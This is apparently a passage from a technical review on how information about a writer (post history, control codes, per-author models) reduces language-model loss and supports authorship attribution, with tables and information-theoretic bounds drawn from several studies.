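Additional context usually lowers the loss, even in studies that aren't about authors. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that a large majority of earlier studies found lower perplexity with longer contexts, and that perplexity keeps falling as the context grows from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. But we can't use those results to estimate how much of HaRT's gain comes from longer context rather than author information, because the earlier part of a long document often has the same author as the rest.

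A later test suggests that HaRT's gap depends heavily on which posts are tested. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, report perplexities of 36.39 for the GPT-2 baseline and 28.24 for HaRT, a gap of only 0.37 bits per token. They describe their data as the Facebook posts from the original study. If they used only those posts, and half the tokens in the original test came from Twitter, the gap on tweets must have been about 1.4 bits.

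Automated accounts might explain such a large gap on Twitter. An account that posts the temperature every hour in the same format is much easier to predict from several messages than from one. Soni and colleagues removed duplicate tweets from the newer part of their data, but they don't describe a filter for automated accounts.

### Controls for an author's history

To isolate the effect of the writer, an experimenter could keep the amount of earlier text constant and change where it comes from. Each kind of text in this table shares different things with the post to be predicted:

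| Earlier text supplied | Conventions of the platform | Subject and current events | Writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random posts by strangers | Same | Different | Different |
| Strangers' posts on the same subject, from the same hours | Same | Same | Different |
| The person's posts on other subjects | Same | Different | Same |
| The person's latest posts | Same | Same | Same |

The best estimate of the writer's contribution is the difference in loss between the second and last rows. The difference between the first and third rows is another estimate, and comparing the two would show whether the benefit depends on already knowing the subject. Shuffling the person's posts and measuring the change in loss would show how much their order matters, which would help separate lasting habits from continuing conversations.

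Soni and colleagues didn't run any of these controls. They did train a version of HaRT without the user vector, so nothing carried over from one block of a person's posts to the next, but they tested it only on classifying tweets. After fine-tuning, it scored 68.7 out of 100 on identifying the writer's stance on an issue and 77.0 on sentiment, compared with 71.1 and 78.3 for the full model. They don't report perplexity for the version without the user vector, which would show how much the vector adds to ordinary context when predicting text.

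Using strangers' posts for comparison could exaggerate the value of having the right person's posts. HaRT has only been trained on sequences that each come from one person, so it would use a stranger's posts as if the writer of the next post had written them. Its loss could then be higher than with no history. Training on both same-person and mixed-author sequences, with a marker showing which is which, would reduce this problem.

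A long delay between the history and the test also removes much of the effect of current events and unfinished conversations. In *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation* (Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2020), the personal information came from 3,265 Reddit users' comments in 2016, and the test used their comments from 2018. The researchers counted each person's sequences of up to three words and mixed the resulting predictions with those of a general LSTM:

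probability = α × personal probability + (1 − α) × general probability

They gave the personal model more weight when more of the user's words were in the shared vocabulary. Perplexity fell for 80 percent of users and by 5.2 percent on average, or roughly 0.08 bits per token. Choosing the best α for each user in hindsight raised the average improvement to only 6.1 percent.

This is less than a tenth of HaRT's gap, but the delay is only one of the differences. Word counts are a crude way to use someone's history, and many Reddit users don't write much. In the larger dataset that Shao and colleagues used for the general model, half the users wrote 20 or fewer comments a year, and the average comment had 13 tokens. Testing HaRT with a year's delay would better measure how much of its gain lasts.

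### Predicting people from their contacts' posts

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) compares a person's own posts with other people's, including strangers'. The data cover 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each mentioned most often. The researchers used software and human raters to remove automated and company accounts from the main group.

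They didn't train a language model. Their method estimates uncertainty from how often a person repeats earlier sequences of words:

bits per word = N × log₂ N ÷ (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N)

N is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at word i that hasn't appeared before. Take the six words "good morning all good morning Boston". The first three words are new, so each has a length of 1. From the second "good", the sequence has to reach "Boston" before it is new, so its length is 3. The last two lengths are 2 and 1. The lengths add up to 9, which gives 6 × 2.58 ÷ 9, or 1.72 bits per word. Six different words would give 2.58 bits. An estimate from six words is unreliable, but it converges on the true value as the text gets longer, provided the text's statistical properties don't change.

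To measure how well a contact's posts predict someone's words, Bagrow and colleagues search for the same sequences in the contact's earlier posts. With several contacts, they use the longest match in any contact's posts. They then calculate the *predictability*, the highest possible probability of guessing the person's next word correctly, given that uncertainty and the size of the person's vocabulary.

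| Earlier posts searched | Bits per word | Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own | 6.6 | 53% |
| Closest contact | 8.4 | 39% |
| 15 closest contacts | 6.3 | 57% |
| Unlimited contacts | 5.8 | 61% |
| Unlimited contacts and the person's own | | 64% |
| Unlimited strangers | | 51% |

(The figures for one and 15 contacts come from the curves that the researchers fitted to their results, and those for unlimited contacts are extrapolations.)

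Posts from eight or nine contacts predict a person's posts roughly as well as the person's own earlier posts do. Once the contacts' posts are available, the person's own add only about three percentage points. So most of what someone's history contributes to this measure is also in their friends' posts, and that part doesn't identify the individual.

Some of the predictive information in contacts' posts is common to everybody. In one control, the researchers replaced a person's real contacts with random users. In another, they replaced each contact's tweet with a random English tweet from the same hour. Predictability approached 51 percent in both cases, only two points below the value for the person's own past posts, although this required posts by many people instead of one. With a single contact, random tweets from the same hours predicted the person's posts better than a random user's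 tweets did, which suggests that shared events help.

But recent posts contributed less than HaRT's advantage might suggest. Excluding everything a person had written in the previous four hours lowered predictability by 1.4 percent, and extending the exclusion to 24 hours lowered it by another 0.4 percent. On this measure, most of the value of someone's earlier writing comes from sequences they have used over a longer period.

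The estimator misses much of what a language model could use. It counts only exact repetitions, so it underestimates how predictable a person is if they always write about cricket but vary the wording. The researchers also removed capital letters and most punctuation, which can be distinctive. For example, Welch and colleagues' personal word vectors reduced the loss on punctuation more than on most kinds of words. The individual's own contribution could therefore be larger than three points for a model that uses style.

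Predictability, as Bagrow and colleagues measure it, is better understood as an estimate of what the searched posts can contribute. They describe it as an upper limit for any method, but a pretrained model has also learned English from other sources. Testing HaRT with contacts' posts in place of the person's own would show whether the overlap is as large for a language model.

### Age, personality and group norms

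Instead of someone's whole history, a model can use a group they belong to, such as people over 45. In their 2024 comparison, Soni and colleagues combined the two approaches in a model called GRIT. It works like HaRT, but it also learns to predict the person's age or their score for openness (a personality trait) from the user vectors, without ever receiving the age or score as input.

The last two columns show how closely each model's estimates of age and openness correlated with the real values, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

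| Model | Perplexity | Gap in bits per token | Age | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, single messages | 36.39 | | 0.839 | 0.521 |
| HaRT | 28.24 | 0.37 | 0.868 | 0.619 |
| GRIT, trained to predict age | 31.77 | 0.20 | 0.890 | 0.658 |
| GRIT, trained to predict openness | 30.32 | 0.26 | 0.884 | 0.643 |

Both versions of GRIT estimate people's characteristics better than HaRT does, but predict their words less well. Similarly, in Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiments, probes recovered different amounts of information about the source from models with the same loss. So recovering someone's age from a model's activations can't show how much that information improves the model's predictions.

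GRIT's higher perplexity may have come from how it was trained, so it doesn't mean that knowing someone's age makes their writing harder to predict. GRIT had to balance two training goals, and learning to estimate age may have taken capacity away from predicting text. It also trained on at most four blocks per person, whereas the original HaRT used eight. Giving HaRT the person's age as an input would more directly test the loss gap for a group attribute.

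Grouping people by online community may be more informative than grouping them by age. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) compares the perplexity of three models of Reddit users' language. The model that ignored conformity to group norms did worst on all but one part of the test data, usually by a large margin. The paper suggests that conformity could explain most of the variation in what individuals write. However, the models predict only selected terms and leave out common words such as "the", so the results mostly reflect what people discuss rather than how they write.

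### History in an 8-billion-parameter model

A larger model might have already learned enough about different kinds of people to need less history. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 65 times the size of the GPT-2 model behind HaRT. They trained one version on each person's documents in sequence, with up to 8,192 tokens per person, and another on the same collection as separate documents. The two versions have the same architecture, unlike HaRT and its baseline, the GPT-2 model trained on single messages.

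The results are scores on classification and estimation tasks, so they don't provide a loss gap. In this table, a simple classifier uses the model's activations to predict the star rating of a book review or the writer's occupation. The maximum score is 100, and higher is better.

| Further training | History supplied at evaluation | Book rating | Occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 59.90 | 47.48 |
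| None | Yes | 57.80 | 53.59 |
| Separate documents | No | 61.18 | 50.61 |
| Documents grouped by writer | No | 61.15 | 47.38 |
| Documents grouped by writer | Yes | 61.88 | 54.73 |

For book ratings, training and evaluating with the writer's history raised the score by about 2 points over the original Llama. Training on the same text as separate documents produced almost two thirds of that increase. Without this control, Soni and colleagues could have attributed the whole improvement to the writer's history.

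The original Llama did worse on book reviews when it received the writer's other reviews. It could process enough text to use them, but they seem to have made the current review harder to classify. Training on grouped documents removed this problem. The researchers adjusted only about 0.17 percent of the model's parameters, so more extensive training might have produced larger gains.

For occupation, history helped both versions in the table, as expected, since someone may mention their job in only one of many posts. The version without history received the same posts but processed them separately and then combined its answers. Much of the benefit could come from finding the one revealing post, without any change in how the model predicts the person's other words.

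A person's history can also mislead a model that relies on it too much. One reviewer, after posting a series of long complaints about other businesses, praised the food at a Chinese restaurant and gave it four stars. A fine-tuned model predicted four stars from the review alone, but one star when it also had the complaints. In text prediction, a model would similarly have a higher loss if it predicted that someone would repeat an opinion or phrase they had abandoned.

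Soni and colleagues also set aside documents by 4,450 people for testing. To make the comparison missing from the HaRT results, researchers could measure the loss on these documents with each person's own history as context, and then with an equal amount of text by someone else on the same subject.

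## Control codes and identifying the writer from likelihoods

The experiments so far give a model information about the writer and measure how much better it predicts the text. The same probabilities can also help identify the writer if a text is much more probable under one writer's name than under another's. Studies that use them this way often find clear differences between the right source and the wrong ones, but these differences aren't loss gaps between predictions made with and without information about the writer.

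### A code for every source

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, 45 Reddit forums, Amazon reviews, news articles and other collections. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and started each one with a *control code* for its source, such as "Reviews" or "Horror". The model was therefore never trained to predict text without a code.

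Users choose a code to steer what the model writes. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a comment that the knife "does the job well" under the Reviews code, and a scene with a scream and a giant spider under the Horror code. The addresses of many web pages work as additional codes. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair, Obama and Cameron, or Trump and May, depending on the year in the address.

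The body of the paper does not report the loss with and without the codes. As with the addresses that steered MeCo, the examples show that the code matters but not how much. As in the grammar experiments, the examples may also exaggerate the effect on prediction, because Keskar and colleagues recommend almost always choosing the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition.

Giving an ideal predictor the control code could reduce its loss only slightly. With a hypothetical 64 equally common codes, the reduction would be at most 6 bits per sequence on average, or about 0.02 bits per token in a 256-token sequence.

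### From a text back to its source

To find the likely source of a text, Keskar and colleagues run the model on it once under each code and apply Bayes' rule:

probability of a code given the text ∝ probability of the text under that code × starting probability of the code

The example below uses invented probabilities for the sentence "The knife arrived early" under two codes.

| Token | Probability under Reviews | Probability under Horror | Bits under Reviews | Bits under Horror | Evidence for Reviews in bits |
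| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1/16 | 1/8 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| knife | 1/256 | 1/128 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| arrived | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| early | 1/64 | 1/128 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Total | | | 23 | 27 | +4 |

The *log-likelihood* of a text is the logarithm of its probability, which equals minus its total loss. Here the log-likelihood is 4 bits higher under Reviews than under Horror, and this evidence multiplies the odds of Reviews by 2⁴, or 16. If the codes start with even odds, Reviews then has a probability of 94 percent. If horror stories were 64 times as common as reviews, the same evidence would bring the odds of Reviews to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent.

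Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same starting probability because they found that probabilities based on the amount of training text favoured the large sources too heavily. The texts they tested were mostly single sentences, which may not contain enough evidence to overcome a large difference in starting probabilities.

Many of the results are plausible. The model ranked a legal advice forum first for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" and Project Gutenberg first for the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet. But its first choice for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when it didn't. This suggests that the log-likelihoods of the leading sources must sometimes differ by only a few bits. Keskar and colleagues give examples but no accuracy rate, so we don't know how often the method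 finds the true source.

A researcher could also use the scores that identify the source to calculate the missing loss gap. Averaging the text's probabilities under all the codes, weighted by the starting odds, gives the probability that an updating predictor would assign to the text. In the knife example with even odds, this predictor's loss is 23.9 bits. Withholding the source therefore adds 0.9 bits to the loss, compared with 4 bits for giving the wrong source. Salesforce has released the model, so a researcher could do this calculation for real texts, provided the model doesn't discount codes that the text contradicts.

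### One model for each author

*Authorship attribution* is the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Researchers can do this without labels by training a separate model for each candidate. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) further trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each author's known writing, then assigned each test document to the author whose model gave it the lowest perplexity.

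| Type of text | Authors | Texts per author | Average length in tokens | Accuracy | Right author in top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blogs | 50 | 1,300 | 122 | 83.6% | 93.0% |
| News | 50 | 100 | 506 | 74.9% | 94.0% |
| *Guardian* articles | 13 | 34 | 1,052 | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Film reviews | 62 | 1,000 | 349 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Accuracy varied greatly between authors. In the first news collection, it was 14 percent for one writer and 100 percent for several others. A much simpler method based on short sequences of words or characters did slightly better than the GPT-2 models on both news collections.

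Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, used whole books by eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. For each author, they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 643,041 tokens, then measured its loss on one held-out book by that author and on books by the other seven. They repeated this ten times with different samples. Every book had its lowest loss under its own author's model, an accuracy of 100 percent.

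Both papers present the differences in loss mainly in graphs. Stropkay and colleagues also report t-statistics, which compare the average difference with how much the losses vary between runs. These range from 16 to 51 for the eight authors, so chance can't explain the differences, but they don't show how large the differences are in bits.

In one blog post that Huang and colleagues examine, most words are about equally predictable under the models of the two leading candidates. A few words, such as "refuses" and "painfully", are more predictable under the true author's model, and "crappy" is more predictable under the other candidate's.

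### Separating style from subject

A model trained on Herman Melville's books could recognise another of his by its ships and sailors. To find out what their models relied on, Stropkay and colleagues trained new models on altered text. One version kept the content words and replaced every function word with the same marker, and another did the reverse. A third replaced each word with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". The table gives the t-statistics, and a higher value means a clearer difference between the author's own books and other people's.

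| Author | Full text | Content words only | Function words only | Parts of speech only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austen | 50.6 | 25.5 | −0.5 | 5.7 |
| Baum | 48.4 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Wells | 35.7 | 15.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Fitzgerald | 25.9 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Melville | 23.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Thompson | 22.4 | 3.3 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Twain | 16.7 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Dickens | 16.4 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

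Stropkay and colleagues conclude that the models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors by content words, five by function words and three by parts of speech. The difference between content and function words was not statistically significant overall. Function words depend much less on topic, so the five successes are good evidence that the models learned something about style. But the table shows that no single kind of word captures everyone's style. Melville is easy to recognise from the full text but hard to recognise from any altered version, perhaps because his habits lie in how he combines function and content words.

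The result for parts of speech may underestimate how much grammar helps identify the writer. Stropkay and colleagues stopped training each of the original models when its loss reached 3.0 in natural-log units. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 45 tags produces a loss of only about 3.8. If they used the same stopping point for the altered text, the part-of-speech models may have stopped training before learning much about sentence structure.

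Two of the novelists provide a more natural control for subject, because L. Frank Baum created the *Oz* series and Ruth Plumly Thompson continued it. The fifteenth book was originally published under Baum's name, but scholars now credit Thompson, and Thompson's model had the lower loss on it. On a non-Oz book by each writer, that writer's model also did better. At least for this pair, then, comparing the models' losses can distinguish two writers on the same subject and identify one writer across subjects. Recurring characters could still have helped with the *Oz* book.

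*Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) used a similar control. It used one small network for each of 16 courses, two of which had the same instructor. The networks confused these two courses more often than simple word-sequence models did, which the paper takes as a sign that the networks relied more on the instructor than on the topic.

Huang and colleagues also measured perplexity on one class of words at a time and found that content words, especially nouns, carry more information about the author than function words do. They present this as a challenge to the traditional view that function words are the best evidence of authorship. However, nouns could be more informative largely because writers have favourite subjects. The film reviews in their data partly control for this, because people rarely review the same film twice and different people often review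 the same film. Accuracy was highest on these reviews, but a person who reviews only horror films would still be recognisable by subject.

Another approach is to supply the content separately, so that the writing sample helps mainly through its style. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) first have a language model paraphrase a text in a neutral style. Another model then predicts the original from the paraphrase, given one sample of a candidate's writing and that sample's neutral paraphrase as an example. The method picks the candidate whose samples make the original most probable on average, and it requires no training on the candidates.

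One of their tests used fan fiction in which the known and disputed stories are set in different fictional worlds. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters identified 70.5 percent of the authors, while one with 1 billion identified 52.2 percent. The larger model also did better on the other two fiction collections, but not on a noisy collection of company emails. A paraphrase doesn't preserve every detail, so some of the sample's benefit could still come from content. But larger models seem to learn more from a sample of someone's style. If they also learn more from the opening of the text itself, the author's name should help them less.

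### The penalty for assuming the wrong author

One author's model predicts another author's book as if the first author had written it, and it cannot switch to a different author. A model without author information is not tied to one author. The table shows how much this matters for the 90 percent and 10 percent writers, measured by average total loss over 100 letters.

| What the predictor does | Total loss in bits | Excess over the known-author predictor |
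| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes the right writer | 47 | 0 |
| Isn't told, and updates its odds | 48 | 1 |
| Isn't told, and never updates | 100 | 53 |
| Assumes the wrong writer | 301 | 254 |

The excess in the last row, the *wrong-author penalty*, is 2.54 bits per letter. This average is called the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two writers. The total penalty grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas not being told the author adds at most 1 bit over the whole text.

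The two quantities can move in opposite directions. If the writers differ more, assuming the wrong one harms prediction more, but a predictor that updates as it reads also needs fewer letters to identify the right one. For most of a long text, knowing the name then no longer improves its predictions.

Identifying one of the eight novelists takes 3 bits if all are equally likely, so telling an ideal predictor familiar with all eight who wrote a 50,000-token book would save at most 0.00006 bits per token. By contrast, if the wrong author's model had a loss half a bit per token higher than the right author's (an invented figure), its total loss over the same book would be 25,000 bits higher.

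Stropkay and colleagues' loss differences also reflect gaps in each model's training data. Many of the words in a novel by H. G. Wells never appear in the training data of a model trained only on Austen. An ordinary language model given Austen as the author by mistake would still have been trained on those words, and its predictions could recover as the story went on. Huang and colleagues' models all started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so the differences between them should come mostly from what each model learned about its author.

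Their method also produces a table of every token's loss under every author's model, which the usual loss-gap experiments lack. The label-averaging procedure could use this table to estimate the inference benefit for 50 real writers, and the right author's model would also give the known-author loss.

This version of the procedure builds the author's habits into the model's parameters, so there is no label for the model to override. A model tuned on the wrong author can still adapt to a text while processing it, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The estimate could also be too large, because Huang and colleagues trained each model for 100 passes through the author's texts. If this made the models overconfident, they would give too little probability to other people's words.

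### How much text it takes

The loss gap should disappear sooner when fewer tokens are enough to identify the author. An earlier version of the GPT-2 study, *ALMs* (Huang, Murakami and Grieve, 2024), tested the method on shortened texts. With 50 bloggers, the method needed 20 tokens to reach 60 percent accuracy and 40 to reach 70 percent. With 50 news writers, it needed 70 and 400 tokens to reach the same levels.

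*Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, converts an error rate into a limit on the uncertainty that remains. If a method chooses among N authors and is wrong a fraction e of the time, then

remaining uncertainty ≤ H(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

H(e) is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right, which is at most 1 bit. The second term covers the uncertainty about which other author is correct when the choice is wrong. For 60 percent accuracy with 50 authors, the remaining uncertainty about the author is at most 0.97 + 0.4 × 5.61, or 3.2 bits. Identifying one of 50 equally likely authors takes 5.6 bits, so the text must have provided at least 2.4 bits.

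The table shows this for both versions of the study and for Welch and colleagues' Reddit data. In the Reddit data, choosing the model with the lowest perplexity identified the correct user among 100 for 36.1 percent of posts.

| Text | Authors | Tokens read | Accuracy | Bits learned about the author, at least | Bits remaining, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 29 on average | 36.1% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
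| Blogs | 50 | 20 | 60% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Blogs | 50 | 40 | 70% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Blogs | 50 | 122 on average | 83.6% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| News | 50 | 70 | 60% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| News | 50 | 400 | 70% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| News | 50 | 506 on average | 74.9% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The mutual-information identity implies that the bits learned about the author from a passage equal an ideal predictor's loss gap summed over that passage. The bits still unlearned are the most the gap can total over the rest of the text. If the shortened texts are the openings of documents, the gap for blogs averages at least 0.12 bits per token over the first 20 tokens and at most 0.03 over the remaining 102 tokens of an average post. For news, it averages at least 0.035 bits per token over the first 70 tokens and at most 0.007 over the rest of an average article. These limits apply to a predictor that already knows all 50 writers' habits,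 and they include whatever the writers' subjects reveal.

A rough rule connects these lengths to the wrong-author penalty:

tokens needed ≈ log₂ (number of candidates) ÷ wrong-author penalty per token

With a penalty of 0.2 bits per token (an invented figure), identifying the writer would take about 28 tokens with 50 candidates and about 100 with a million. That is less than four times as much text for 20,000 times as many candidates. But a million people will include some who write very much alike. The penalty for confusing them is much smaller than average, so telling them apart would take more text than the rule suggests.

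The news results illustrate this problem. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), on identifying the language model that produced a text, derives error limits with terms that fall exponentially as the text gets longer. The error rate for identifying the news writers falls much more slowly, from 40 to 30 percent as the text grows from 70 tokens to 400. The models may be barely able to tell some of these writers apart, having learned from only about 100 texts by each.

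GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a better predictor could extract more information from the same words, so the true number of tokens needed may be lower. Newer models can also identify authors using much less writing by each candidate. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that a Bayesian method using Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was right about 85 percent of the time with ten candidates and one writing sample for each. By Fano's inequality, the method extracted at least 2.2 of the 3.3 bits needed to pick one of ten candidates. The tests used film reviews and blogs, and measuring accuracy on progressively shorter versions of the same texts would show how much text the model needs.

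Miralles-González and colleagues come closer to measuring this within a text. They compared the log probability of each token in short Reddit passages with and without a sample of the author's writing. The median gain from the sample was much higher for the first few tokens and then levelled off, as we would expect if the text gradually replaces the sample as evidence of style. But any sample also shows the model what kind of output to produce, which would help most at the start even if a stranger had written it. Subtracting the gain that strangers' samples give at each position would separate the two effects.

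An older experiment found a similar decline for subject matter. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) described each author by the topics they tend to write about. Knowing a scientific paper's authors lowered perplexity mainly when the model had seen few of the paper's words. The model ignores word order and leaves out the most common words, so it can't show whether the benefit of knowing someone's style fades as quickly.
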